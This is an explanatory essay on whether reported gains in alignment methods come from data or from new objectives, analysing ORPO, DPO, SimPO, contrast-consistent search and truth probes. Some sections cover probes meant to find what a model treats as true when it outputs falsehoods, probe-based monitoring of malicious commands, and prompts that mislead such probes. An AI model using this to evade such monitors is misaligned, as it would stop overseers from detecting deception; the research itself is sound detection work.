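# Data Construction or New Objectives: What Explains Reported Gains in AI Alignment Methods

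## What does it mean to credit a gain to the data or to the objective?

Alignment methods are techniques for getting an AI model to behave as its developers intend, or for checking whether it does. Most current ones apply to language models. Researchers typically assemble examples, choose an objective (the loss or reward that training optimises), run the training and report a score. They tend to name a new method after its objective, but they often also use new examples, different prompt wording or a longer search for good settings, and the reported score reflects all of these changes combined. It matters which change produced the gain, because a developer who copies the loss without the examples may see little improvement.

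Hong, Lee and Thorne (2024), in *ORPO*, proposed odds ratio preference optimization, which trains a language model on preference pairs (two responses to one prompt, one marked as better). They compared their models with Zephyr β, a chat model that other developers had used an older method, direct preference optimization (DPO), to build from the same base model, Mistral 7B. On AlpacaEval 1.0, where GPT-4 judges how often a model's answers beat those of an older OpenAI model, the best ORPO model won 91.41% of the time and Zephyr β 90.60%. But that ORPO model was trained on a cleaned version of UltraFeedback, the public preference dataset behind Zephyr β. With the original version, ORPO scored 87.92%. Hong and colleagues disclosed this and said that they trained the model on cleaned data to show the effect of data quality.

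Something close to the missing run, DPO on better pairs, already existed. Argilla, a data-annotation company, had noticed that UltraFeedback gave high scores to some bad responses. It rebuilt the pairs from a different set of ratings, which changed the preferred response in about half of them, and reran Zephyr's DPO recipe with nothing else altered. Argilla's *Model Card for Notus 7B v1* reports a score of 91.42%. With better pairs, then, the scores for the old and new objectives differ by a hundredth of a point, on a test with an error of about one point. The comparison isn't exact, because Argilla's pairs are a relative of the cleaned set that ORPO used, and the DPO models started from a version of Mistral that had already been through supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which a model learns to imitate example responses. ORPO skips that stage and doesn't need the frozen second copy of the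 model that DPO uses, and those savings come from the objective regardless of the win rate.

### Four families of method

A probe is a small classifier trained on a model's internal activations, the lists of numbers that its layers compute on the way to an output. Researchers run the model on labelled examples, say true and false statements, record an activation vector $h_i$ for each, and fit a weight vector $w$ and an offset $b$ by minimising the logistic loss:

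$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{probe}} = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big[z_i \log \sigma(w^\top h_i + b) + (1-z_i)\log\big(1-\sigma(w^\top h_i + b)\big)\Big]$$

Here $n$ is the number of examples, $z_i$ is the label (1 if the property holds, 0 if it doesn't), and $\sigma(u) = 1/(1+e^{-u})$ turns any number into a probability. The loss is small when the probe assigns high probability to the correct labels. The usual measure of success is accuracy on examples outside the training set.

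A reward model scores responses, and the score should track what people prefer. It learns from a dataset $D$ of preference pairs. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook, derives the standard loss from the Bradley-Terry model, which makes the probability that a judge prefers one response depend only on the difference between the two scores:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{reward}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_c,y_r)\sim D}\Big[\log \sigma\big(r_\theta(x,y_c) - r_\theta(x,y_r)\big)\Big]$$

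Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_c$ is the chosen response, $y_r$ is the rejected one, $r_\theta$ is the score, $\theta$ is the model's adjustable parameters, and $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over the dataset. Researchers check how often the reward model ranks unseen pairs correctly, or how good a language model becomes when it trains against the scores. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians that shares its title with the textbook, show that if the score is a weighted sum of activations, this loss is logistic regression on the difference between the two responses' activations. A linear reward model is therefore in effect a probe that learns from pairs. Probes and reward models use nearly the same loss but arrange their examples differently.

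Preference training changes the language model itself. In the older method, proximal policy optimization (PPO), the model writes responses, a reward model gives each one a score $r(x,y)$, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. Training maximizes $\mathbb{E}[r(x,y)] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$, the expected reward minus a penalty for drifting from a frozen reference copy of the model. Here $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ is the probability that the model in training gives response $y$ to prompt $x$, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the same probability for the reference copy, KL measures how far apart the two distributions are, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty.

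DPO gets to a related place without a separate reward model. The best possible solution of PPO's target has a known form: the reference probability multiplied by $\exp(r/\beta)$ and rescaled. Solving that for the reward gives $r = \beta \log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ plus a term that depends only on the prompt. The extra term cancels when one subtracts the scores of two responses to the same prompt, so the expression can go straight into the Bradley-Terry loss:

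$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_c,y_r)\sim D}\Big[\log \sigma\big(s_\theta(x,y_c) - s_\theta(x,y_r)\big)\Big], \qquad s_\theta(x,y) = \beta\,\big(\log \pi_\theta(y\mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\big)$$

The score $s_\theta$ replaces the reward model's score. It is high when the model being trained gives a response more probability than the reference copy does.

For both routes the measurements are benchmark scores and win rates, nowadays mostly with another language model as judge.

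A steering vector is a direction that researchers add to a model's activations while it generates text. In the version that Lambert describes for personality traits, a language model drafts pairs of system prompts, one to bring out a trait such as sycophancy and one to suppress it. The target model answers under both prompts. The vector $v$ is the average activation over the answers that show the trait minus the average over the others. Steering replaces each activation $h$ with $h + \alpha v$, where $\alpha$ sets the strength, and researchers then measure how strongly the trait appears in the output. This simplest form has no training loss. Researchers choose the layer and the strength by trial, and the contrasting examples determine the vector.

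Researchers sometimes probe and steer models using a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a network that represents activations as a combination of a few features from a large learned dictionary. They can then use a feature as a probe input or a steering direction.

### Where a gain can come from

At least seven parts of such a package can move the final score.

- Data construction: the choice, generation, pairing, labelling and filtering of examples. Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *When Data is the Algorithm*, ran identical DPO training on five public preference datasets. Starting from a Llama model that averaged 50.09 across 14 benchmarks, they ended anywhere from 50.16 to 53.96 depending on the dataset. In four of the five, an independent reward model agreed with the dataset's label on only 70–80% of pairs.
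- The prompt template, which is the fixed wording around an example. It matters in training: Lambert mentions two open maths datasets that mark the final answer differently, so that a model trained on both can do worse than a model trained on one. In evaluation the effect can be brutal, with formatting alone taking a score from 60% to nearly zero.
- Preprocessing, such as normalising activations before a probe trains on them. Contrast-consistent search, a probing method that uses no labels, includes a step of this kind.
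- The starting model. With their best dataset, Djuhera and colleagues reached 53.96 from Llama and 59.56 from Qwen, a bigger gap than the one between their best and worst datasets. The whole gap was there before DPO began: the two models started 6.46 points apart, and DPO narrowed that to 5.60.
- The objective. Meng, Xia and Chen (2024), in *SimPO*, replaced DPO's ratio to a reference model with the average log probability per token, and added a target margin between the two responses. When they took the averaging out again, the win rate of one model fell from 21.5% to 11.9%.
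- Tuning, the search over settings such as the learning rate. Lipton and Steinhardt (2018), in *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship*, recall a run of improvements in language modelling that their authors had put down to new architectures. A later re-analysis traced them to better tuning, and on equal terms a network design hardly modified since 1997 came out on top.
- Scoring: the benchmark, the judge and the metric. Lambert cites standard deviations of 0.25 to 1.5 points on most current post-training evaluations even when nobody touches the setup. Test questions can also leak into training data. Argilla warned that its own result on TruthfulQA, a test of truthfulness, was probably inaccurate because UltraFeedback contains prompts from that test.

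Overall, Lambert judges that the choice among DPO-like algorithms matters far less than the starting model and the data. That may well be right on average, but it can't settle any particular case. Lambert also reports that reinforcement learning methods still slightly outperform DPO in comparisons that control for the data.

### Credit as a counterfactual

The most useful meaning of credit is counterfactual. A part's credit is how much the new method's score drops after returning that part to its old state and keeping the rest of the method as published.

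Meng and colleagues' results show why the data and the objective need to be varied separately, although comparisons that change both at once are more common. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct with DPO and with SimPO, first on pairs labelled by one reward model and later on pairs labelled by a stronger one. Suppose they had published only that DPO with the old labels had a 40.3% win rate on AlpacaEval 2 and that SimPO with the new labels had 53.7%. Those two results could not show how much of the 13.4-point gain came from the labels and how much from the objective. The new objective might account for all of the gain or none of it, or it might have lowered the win rate while the new labels raised it by more. The last possibility is realistic, since ORPO scored 2.7 points below Zephyr β with the original pairs. More random seeds or a larger test set would measure the total gain more precisely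 but would not show how to divide it.

Meng and colleagues also published the other two combinations, so this is a crossed experiment, meaning it tests both the old and new objectives on both the old and new data. The main figures below are length-controlled win rates, which correct for the judge's bias toward long answers. Raw win rates are in brackets.

| | Old labels | New labels |
|---|---|---|
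| DPO | 40.3% (37.9%) | 48.2% (47.5%) |
| SimPO | 44.7% (40.5%) | 53.7% (47.5%) |

From the bottom-right cell, going back to DPO lowers the length-controlled win rate by 5.5 points and going back to the old labels lowers it by 9.0, so both the objective and the labels get credit, the labels more. (The two losses add up to slightly more than 13.4, which leaves open how to divide the overlap.) On raw win rates, the labels add 7.0 points and the objective adds none, because SimPO's answers were shorter and only the length-controlled metric adjusts for that. If a judge's preference for longer answers is a bias, as seems right, the objective keeps its 5.5 points, but its credit depends on the scoring rule.

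The 9.0 points also need a caveat, because Meng and colleagues gave SimPO new settings when they switched labels, and the figure covers both changes. The definition is generally difficult to apply because the "old state" of a part has to be a fair one. Someone who restores the old loss but keeps settings chosen for the new one will handicap the old loss and give the new one too much credit.

How much credit one part of a method deserves also depends on the other parts. Meng and colleagues tried adding SimPO's length averaging to DPO. In one setup, where the preference data had a strong length bias, DPO's win rate rose from 15.1% to 21.0%. In another, where preferred and rejected responses were about equally long, it fell from 26.8% to 21.7%. The effect of the same change to the objective depended on the data, so the credit a part earns in one paper doesn't necessarily carry over to another.

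The objective and the data are sometimes hard to change separately. DPO trains on a fixed set of preference pairs, while PPO trains on responses the model generates during training, so replacing one with the other changes both the objective and the examples. To separate their effects, an experimenter has to build an intermediate method, such as a DPO variant that collects new pairs during training.

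### A missing comparison and an ignored one

When a gain ends up credited to the wrong part, one of two quite different things has usually gone wrong.

Some papers lack the comparison that would separate the effect of the data from that of the objective. Lipton and Steinhardt complained in 2018 that papers too often propose many changes without an ablation, an experiment that removes one change at a time, and they suspected that reviewers' taste for technical novelty encourages this. The complaint still applies. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) describes a typical bundle of a new architecture, a custom loss and a data augmentation, and points out that the headline result compares only the whole bundle with the baseline. Choosing the right ablations also takes some skill. In *AblationBench* (2025), ten PhD students in machine learning planned ablations for papers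 after reading truncated versions of the text, and their plans only partly matched the reference ablations (an F1 score of 0.66, where 1 is a perfect match).

Sometimes a paper publishes the comparison needed to separate the effect of the data from that of the objective, but readers overlook it. Hong and colleagues put both ORPO models in the same table as Zephyr β. Meng and colleagues reported their four combinations of data and objective in appendices, and noted that differences between algorithms shrink as the data improves. Readers who remember only the abstract's figure, a lead over DPO of up to 6.4 points, will miss that, and it's hard to blame Meng and colleagues for it.

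If nobody has run a comparison that separates the effect of the data from that of the objective, the credit is unknown, and the objective may still deserve all of it. Lipton and Steinhardt themselves note that an ablation is neither necessary nor sufficient for understanding a method, and that it sometimes takes too much compute to run. If the comparison exists but readers ignored it, anyone who checks it can see where the credit belongs, and correcting the record takes a citation instead of a training run. Counting both cases as debunked methods overstates how often new objectives fail.

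## Did contrast-consistent search work because of its loss or its contrast pairs?

*Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) introduced contrast-consistent search (CCS), a way of training a probe to find what a language model treats as true even when it outputs something false. CCS uses no human labels, because people may not be able to judge the answers that matter most. Instead, it uses contrast pairs, each made of a statement and its negation, and searches the activations for a direction that gives the two opposite truth values. The paper also reports results for two simpler objectives on the same contrast pairs, and both came within about two points of CCS. This is the most informative comparison in the paper, but many readers overlooked it and remembered only the logical constraint.

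### How the method works

Researchers build a contrast pair by writing out a yes-no question, such as "Are cats mammals?", twice, once followed by "Yes" and once by "No". For sentiment datasets, the endings are "positive" and "negative". One of the two texts for question $i$, $x_i^+$ and $x_i^-$, is true and the other is false, but researchers don't need to know which. Researchers then run both texts through the language model and record the activations at the last token, $\phi(x_i^+)$ and $\phi(x_i^-)$.

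The two activations differ because one text is true and the other isn't, but also, and usually more strongly, because one text ends in "Yes" and the other in "No". To remove the effect of the ending, Burns and colleagues normalise the two halves separately:

$$\tilde{\phi}(x_i^+) = \frac{\phi(x_i^+) - \mu^+}{s^+}, \qquad \tilde{\phi}(x_i^-) = \frac{\phi(x_i^-) - \mu^-}{s^-}$$

Here $\mu^+$ and $s^+$ are the mean and standard deviation of all the "Yes" activations, and $\mu^-$ and $s^-$ are those of the "No" activations. CCS does not work without subtracting the means, but the scaling matters less.

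A linear probe then turns each normalised activation into a probability that the text is true, $p(x) = \sigma(\theta^\top \tilde{\phi}(x) + b)$. Training minimises this loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{CCS}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big[\underbrace{\big(p(x_i^+) - (1-p(x_i^-))\big)^2}_{\text{consistency}} + \underbrace{\min\{p(x_i^+),\,p(x_i^-)\}^2}_{\text{confidence}}\Big]$$

The consistency term is zero when the two probabilities add up to one, and the confidence term is zero when at least one of them is zero. If a probe gives every text a probability of 0.5, the consistency term is zero but the confidence term is 0.25. If it classifies every text as false, with a probability of zero, the confidence term is zero but the consistency term is 1. To keep both terms low, the probe has to give one text in each pair a probability near one and the other a probability near zero.

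To answer a question, CCS averages $p(x_i^+)$ and $1 - p(x_i^-)$ and predicts "Yes" if the result is above 0.5. A probe that gets every answer backwards would have about the same loss, so the loss doesn't determine which of the two groups is the true one. Burns and colleagues evaluated CCS using whichever assignment gave the higher accuracy on the test set.

### The comparison in the original paper

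"Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision" tested contrast-consistent search (CCS) on six language models and ten datasets, with about nine prompt templates per dataset. The main baseline was calibrated zero-shot answering, which involves asking the model directly, comparing the probabilities of the two answers, and shifting the threshold until half of the predictions fall on each side.

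The two simpler objectives work on the differences $c_i = \tilde{\phi}(x_i^+) - \tilde{\phi}(x_i^-)$. One takes the top principal component, the direction along which the differences vary most, and splits the examples at zero. The other, bimodal salience search, looks for a direction along which the differences form two tight clusters, by minimising

$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}\{\theta^\top c_i : \theta^\top c_i < 0\} + \mathrm{Var}\{\theta^\top c_i : \theta^\top c_i \ge 0\}}{\mathrm{Var}\{\theta^\top c_i\}}$$

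This resembles linear discriminant analysis, a standard classification method, but doesn't need labels. Neither objective involves probabilities or negation. The table gives accuracies in percent. The last column is the standard deviation across prompts, so it measures sensitivity to wording and isn't an error bar for the mean.

| | RoBERTa | DeBERTa | GPT-J | T5 | UnifiedQA | Mean | Across prompts |
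|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calibrated zero-shot | 64.3 | 76.3 | 56.0 | 58.8 | 80.4 | 67.2 | 6.1 |
| CCS | 62.1 | 78.5 | 61.7 | 71.5 | 82.1 | 71.2 | 3.2 |
| Bimodal salience search | 62.6 | 76.8 | 60.7 | 69.7 | 79.3 | 69.8 | 4.3 |
| Top principal component | 64.6 | 76.5 | 59.9 | 66.7 | 78.3 | 69.2 | 4.7 |
| Logistic regression with labels | 79.8 | 86.1 | 78.0 | 84.6 | 89.8 | 83.7 | 2.4 |

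In 2023 Scott Emmons pointed out that the top principal component reaches 97% of the accuracy of CCS and the bimodal search reaches 98%. He concluded that the contrast pairs drive almost all of the performance. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) cite his analysis in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* and say that their own experiments largely agree with it.

I think Emmons was mostly right, but the percentages flatter the simple methods, because guessing already gets 50%.

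CCS scores 21.2 points above chance and the top principal component scores 19.2, about 91% as much. The choice of loss looks more important when compared with the four-point gain over calibrated zero-shot answering reported in the paper's abstract, since the top principal component achieves only two of those four points. An appendix table for the same setting gives the simple methods 70.1% and 70.2%, which would cut the loss's share of the gain to about a quarter. Burns and colleagues put the standard error of such averages at no more than about 0.8 points, so a one-point gap could easily be noise, but a two-point gap is probably real.

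The means exclude a sixth model, T0, because its developers had trained it on nine of the ten datasets. That training inflates T0's zero-shot accuracy, but it's a weaker reason to exclude T0 when comparing CCS with the top principal component, since both use the same activations. On T0, CCS scored 77.6%, the bimodal search 76.7% and the top principal component 58.9%. Including T0 would widen the average gap between CCS and the top principal component to nearly five points and leave the bimodal search about one point behind CCS.

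The simple methods also resist misleading prompts, another advertised strength of CCS. Burns and colleagues put a string of absurd wrong answers in front of each question, which lowered UnifiedQA's calibrated zero-shot accuracy from 80.4% to 70.9%. CCS rose from 82.1% to 83.8%, but the bimodal search also rose, from 80.0% to 83.4%, and the top principal component lost only about two points, so this resistance doesn't depend on the CCS loss.

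Some of the remaining gap may come from the threshold rather than from logic. CCS learns the offset $b$ along with the direction, whereas the simple methods always split at zero. If zero is a poor dividing point on some datasets, this extra parameter gives CCS an advantage. Giving the simple methods a fitted threshold, or scoring every method with a measure that doesn't depend on a threshold, would test this explanation. It remains untested on the original benchmark.

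### What the top principal component already contains

A near-tie between two objectives says less if the objectives overlap, and these do. Take any direction in activation space, and let $X$ be the score of a "Yes" text along it and $Y$ the score of the matching "No" text. The top principal component is the direction that maximises the variance of $X - Y$, which expands as follows:

$$\begin{aligned}\mathrm{Var}(X-Y) &= \mathrm{Var}(X) + \mathrm{Var}(Y) - 2\,\mathrm{Cov}(X,Y)\\ &= \underbrace{\mathbb{E}[X^2] + \mathbb{E}[Y^2]}_{\text{confidence}}\;\underbrace{-\,2\,\mathbb{E}[XY]}_{\text{consistency}}\;\underbrace{-\,(\mathbb{E}[X]-\mathbb{E}[Y])^2}_{\text{normalisation}}\end{aligned}$$

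*LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems* (Schouten and Bloem, 2025) credits the first line to Nora Belrose and colleagues. The second line writes out the variances and the covariance. The normalisation term is zero because the preprocessing sets both means to zero. The confidence term is large when scores are far from zero, and the consistency term is positive when the two texts in a pair get scores of opposite sign.

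With scores of 1 and −1, a pair contributes 2 for confidence and 2 for consistency, for a total of 4. With scores of 1 and 1, which would make a statement and its negation both true, it contributes 2 and −2, for a total of 0. So principal component analysis rewards roughly what the CCS loss rewards, although nobody designed it to do so. The match is only partial, because scores of 3 and 1 also total 4, even though a probe that splits at zero would classify both texts as true.

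The near-tie suggests that CCS's particular loss, which is defined on probabilities and minimized by gradient descent, added little on that benchmark. It can't show that consistency is irrelevant, because every method in the comparison used some form of it.

### Taking the loss apart

Schouten and Bloem trained CCS probes on Llama-2-7b with either the consistency term or the confidence term removed from the loss, using five datasets on which the full method works well. The full loss scored 87–100%, the confidence term alone 81–100%, and the consistency term alone only 60–70%. This seems to count against the explanation that CCS works by enforcing logical consistency, since the consistency term was meant to do that and the confidence term was there to block a degenerate solution. Blocking that solution in other ways, such as fixing the length of $\theta$, didn't make the consistency term work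 well on its own.

Their explanation is that the activations hardly vary along many directions. Both texts score close to zero along these directions, so both probabilities are close to 0.5 and add up to one, but this agreement is uninformative. The confidence term pushes the probe toward high-variance directions, where agreement is informative. Probes trained on the confidence term alone found directions close to the first principal component of the activations. The consistency term still seems to have made the results more reliable. On IMDB, a dataset of film reviews, the standard deviation of accuracy across random starting points was 9 points with the confidence term alone and less than one point with the full loss.

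The same paper contains the best evidence for the CCS objective. Schouten and Bloem recorded activations at the answer word and at the full stop after it. At the answer word, CCS and the top principal component were within a point of each other on seven of nine datasets. At the full stop, their results diverged on three. All the columns below use the same pairs, preprocessing and activations, and the CCS figures are medians over 30 random starts.

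| Dataset, at the full stop | CCS | Top principal component | Cross-term method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number comparisons | 92% | 56% | 93% |
| Cities and countries | 98% | 51% | 99% |
| Amazon reviews | 93% | 53% | 93% |
| IMDB reviews | 88% | 87% | 89% |
| Spanish-English translations | 99% | 99% | 99% |

In the three failures, something other than truth varied more between the two texts, and truth was the second or fourth component. Schouten and Bloem's probes had no offset, so the offset can't explain these gaps of 36 to 47 points.

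The cross-term method in the last column is their own and uses no neural-network-style training. It finds the direction along which the sum of a pair's scores varies least relative to the scores themselves. In the notation above, it minimises $\mathbb{E}[(X+Y)^2] - \mathbb{E}[X^2] - \mathbb{E}[Y^2]$, which equals $2\,\mathbb{E}[XY]$. This is the same as maximising the consistency term from the variance expansion without the confidence term. A direction along which nothing varies scores zero on this objective, so the method doesn't favour the meaningless solutions. It matches CCS on all five datasets and fixes the failures of the top principal component. The consistency idea therefore deserves more credit than Emmons gives it, even though the specific CCS loss is replaceable.

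None of these objectives helped when the pairs were bad. On COPA, a dataset about causes and effects, every method scored close to chance at the answer word. The two texts in a pair differed most in whether the suggested event was pleasant. For example, given the premise that a host served dinner to his guests, one ending has the guests going hungry and the other has them being gracious. The second direction that the cross-term method found seemed to capture truth, and it reached 70%.

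### Normalisation needs balanced labels

Burns and colleagues balanced the labels in every dataset, so that each answer was right about half the time. *Ground-Truth Label Imbalance Impairs the Performance of Contrast-Consistent Search*, a write-up of an attempt to replicate their paper, explains why the balance matters. If "Yes" is correct for every question, the average "Yes" activation contains the truth component and the average "No" activation contains its opposite. Subtracting each average from its own set of activations then removes the difference that the probe needs.

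A simple model shows how quickly the signal shrinks as the answers become less balanced. Suppose truth adds $t$ to an activation along some direction, falsehood adds $-t$, and "Yes" is correct for a fraction $r$ of the questions. Before normalisation, the "Yes" texts average $(2r-1)t$ along that direction and the "No" texts average $-(2r-1)t$. After normalisation subtracts these means, the difference within a pair is $4(1-r)t$ where "Yes" is correct and $-4rt$ where "No" is correct. The variance of these differences is $16\,r(1-r)\,t^2$, so an 80/20 split has 64% of the variance of a balanced dataset, a 90/10 split has 36%, and a dataset where one answer is always right has none. Pairs where the more common answer is correct also have the smaller difference, so noise is more likely to flip its sign.

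The replicators found that CCS's performance dropped considerably once the class split reached 20/80 on IMDB, and 10/90 on RTE, a dataset about whether one sentence implies another. They were surprised by how well CCS held up on some datasets. Still, balancing a dataset takes labels, so some of this unsupervised method's accuracy depends on information that the loss never receives. The same is true of any other objective that uses the same normalised pairs.

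In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) retested this with newer models by training probes on proposed solutions to school maths problems. CCS and principal component analysis both did much worse when the training set had only correct solutions than when it was balanced, as expected. But both did at least as well as with the balanced set when all the solutions were incorrect, which the normalisation argument doesn't predict.

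They also tried a task closer to real monitoring, telling malicious sequences of computer commands from safe ones. When 99% or 100% of the training examples were safe, no method that learned from those examples scored above 0.75, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is a perfect ranking. A probe trained with labels on an unrelated and much easier task, comparing the sizes of numbers, scored 0.87 with Llama 3.1 70B but only 0.67 with the 8B model.

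### Prompts with a competing feature

Farquhar and colleagues proved that every yes-or-no feature of the questions can satisfy the CCS loss, although the argument for the loss was that few features other than truth would. Let $h(q_i)$ be 0 or 1 according to any rule, for example whether question $q_i$ has an even number of letters. If $p(x_i^+) = h(q_i)$ and $p(x_i^-) = 1 - h(q_i)$, the two probabilities add up to one and the smaller is zero, so both terms of the loss are zero.

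Their second theorem covers imperfect probes. Given any probe and any set of yes-no answers, some other probe has the same loss and gives exactly those answers. To build it, replace $p$ with $1-p$ on every question where the original probe disagrees with the desired answer. (This requires a symmetric version of the confidence term, which they also used in their experiments.)

The theorems are about which probes exist. A linear probe on real activations can't express most of these rules, and training might not find the ones it can. But given the theorems, a low loss isn't evidence that a probe tracks truth. If a probe does track truth, something besides the loss must help explain why, such as the prompts, the model's activations or the training procedure.

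Farquhar and colleagues then added one of two random words, "Banana" or "Shed", to the end of each film-review prompt given to Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model. All the unsupervised methods had classified the reviews well with ordinary prompts, but their accuracy fell to 50% with the added words. Principal component analysis and k-means, a standard clustering method, separated the prompts by added word instead, as did many of the CCS probes, depending on the random start. In a more natural version, the prompt stated a character's opinion ("Alice thinks it is positive"), and the methods predicted Alice's opinion accurately but the review's sentiment poorly. A probe trained with labels classified the reviews well throughout, so the activations still contained the right answer.

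This is in effect a crossed experiment, with two sets of contrast pairs and several objectives. Changing the pairs moved accuracy from high to chance level, while changing the objective made much less difference. In another test the objective mattered, and CCS did worse than the other methods. The prompt included example answers in which Alice gave wrong topics for texts about companies because she dislikes capitalism. Almost half of the CCS probes then predicted Alice's wrong answers for new company texts, while the other methods mostly predicted the correct ones.

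The prompt template can have a similar effect even without a planted distraction. On TruthfulQA, adding an instruction to interpret questions literally improved accuracy, especially for principal component analysis and k-means. Farquhar and colleagues also found that CCS and principal component analysis agreed on individual questions more often than two independent methods of the same accuracy would.

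Roger (2023), in *What Discovering Latent Knowledge Did and Did Not Find*, had already built several probes with low CCS loss and high accuracy, so the loss didn't identify a single truth direction even in ordinary data. He also used probes with random weights as a baseline, similar to the control tasks in earlier probing work. Levinstein and Herrmann (2024), in *Still no lie detector for language models*, found that CCS failed to generalise in basic ways and argued that consistency alone can't identify what a model believes.

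### Attempts at a fix

*Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (Laurito, Maiya and colleagues, 2024) changed the preprocessing and kept the loss. The original normalisation removes the difference between "Yes" and "No" endings, but the next most prominent difference may not be truth. Cluster-Norm sorts the activations into clusters and normalises within each one, which should also remove a distraction such as Alice's opinion. In the paper's tests, it raised the accuracy of both CCS and the top principal component.

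Canavan and colleagues didn't see that benefit when they added a line to maths prompts in which a professor endorsed one of two solutions, chosen at random. Cluster-Norm did not appreciably improve on the original normalisation for either CCS or principal component analysis. The professor's opinion lowered the accuracy of most methods by more than 10 points. For most methods, changing the punctuation of one solution changed accuracy by less than 5 points, and changing its tense by less than 2. Canavan and colleagues hypothesise that the damage depends on how prominent the distraction is to the model.

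Asking for the right feature in the prompt didn't help much either. When the prompt asked about the factual correctness of political statements, nearly every method still gave answers that tracked left-right leaning more closely than accuracy. The exception was combinations of many principal components. Adding an easy labelled dataset to the CCS objective helped only some of the time.

Newer unsupervised methods have moved away from probes. In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025) search for labels that are logically consistent and that the language model can predict from one another. On small training sets, training on these labels works as well as training on correct human labels. Wen and colleagues also designed a task to defeat the method, in which the better of two poems was always the one that mentioned the sun. The method failed because nothing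 the model had learned about good poems favored mentioning the sun.

Here, too, a simpler procedure produces labels of similar accuracy at a much lower cost, according to Canavan and colleagues. The model labels examples, those labels go into the next prompt as demonstrations, and the process repeats.

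## What explains the success of later probes?

Most later probes learn from labels, and nearly all minimise the logistic loss or a similar one, so the loss can rarely explain why one probe beats another. The other possible explanations are the training examples and the probe's design, which includes the activations it reads, how it combines them across a text, and whether it is linear. An older concern is that a flexible probe may learn the task by itself, so its success may owe little to the language model whose activations it reads.

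### Control tasks

*Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) presents a test for that worry. The probes read the activations of ELMo, an early language model, and assigned each word one of 45 part-of-speech tags. For the control task, each word in the vocabulary was given a random tag that stayed the same wherever the word appeared, so "cat" might always get tag 7. A probe can learn these tags only by memorising which tag goes with which word. Selectivity is a probe's accuracy on the real tags minus the accuracy of the same kind of probe on the random ones.

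| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Neural network, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Neural network, 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The larger network beats the linear probe by 0.1 points on real tags. But it is 21.6 points better at learning meaningless tags, so its tiny lead is poor evidence about what ELMo represents. Shrinking the network lowers its accuracy on real tags by 0.1 points and makes it much more selective.

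Random tags don't perfectly isolate a probe's own capacity. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), a probe that works by prompting the language model scored 74.48% on random tags, which made it look unselective. Other tests in the paper suggested the opposite. Success on random tags also depends on how easily a probe can read a word's identity from the activations. Hewitt and Liang suspected this was why their linear probe was more selective on ELMo's second layer (31.4) than on its first (26.0).

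A selective probe can still have learned the wrong property, if that property goes along with the label in the training data. Researchers can build control labels around a suspected shortcut. The probes in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) predict which hidden states from a model's reasoning will lead to success when patched into another run. Early states succeed more often, so a probe could do well just by reading position. One control therefore shuffles the real labels among states at the same position. All 50 of the main probes beat this control, on average by 0.284 AUROC for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 for Qwen 2.5 7B. (AUROC is the chance that a probe scores a random positive example above a random negative one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.)

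### Truth probes and negated statements

In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) trained probes on simple statements of the form "The city of [city] is in [country]". They compared logistic regression with the difference in means between true and false statements, which is also how a simple steering vector is computed.

Difference in means and logistic regression can find different directions. Suppose truth moves an activation by $(1,0)$ and falsehood by $(-1,0)$, while an unrelated feature moves it back and forth along $(1,1)$. The difference in means points along the truth direction, $(1,0)$. If the unrelated feature varies enough, logistic regression finds $(1,-1)$ instead, because that direction cancels the unrelated feature and separates the training data more cleanly.

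In Marks and Tegmark's transfer tests, the difference in means generalised about as well as the other techniques, so the choice of objective had little effect on accuracy. In interventions on the model, however, the difference-in-means directions changed the outputs more.

The training statements raise a problem that no choice of loss can solve. Among the city statements, truth correlates at 0.85 with how probable the language model finds the text. Among their negations the correlation is −0.63, because after "The city of Paris is not in" the model still expects "France". A simple model shows what follows. Let $\tau$ be 1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and let $p$ be 1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. Suppose the activation contains

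$$h = \tau\,g + \tau p\,a$$

where $g$ is a direction for truth and $a$, at right angles to it, is a direction for how closely the city and the country go together. With only affirmative statements, $p$ is always 1 and the two features agree on every example, so no objective can tell them apart. The difference in means is $2(g+a)$. On negated statements it gives a score of $2\tau(|g|^2-|a|^2)$, which is useless if the two features are equally strong and backwards if association is stronger. With equal numbers of affirmative and negated statements, the difference in means is $2g$, which works on both.

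Marks and Tegmark saw a similar pattern in LLaMA-2-13B. In early layers, the direction separating true from false city statements was opposite to the one for their negations. The two directions were then at right angles and finally aligned, as one would expect if truth gradually became stronger than association. They therefore expected probes to generalise better if the training data included the negations, even though these are the same sentences with "not" inserted. According to *Beyond Liars' Bench* (Moustafa, Feser and Mai, 2026), Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler later found that linear probes often fail when statements switch from affirmative to negated. They addressed this by keeping two directions, one for truth and one for polarity.

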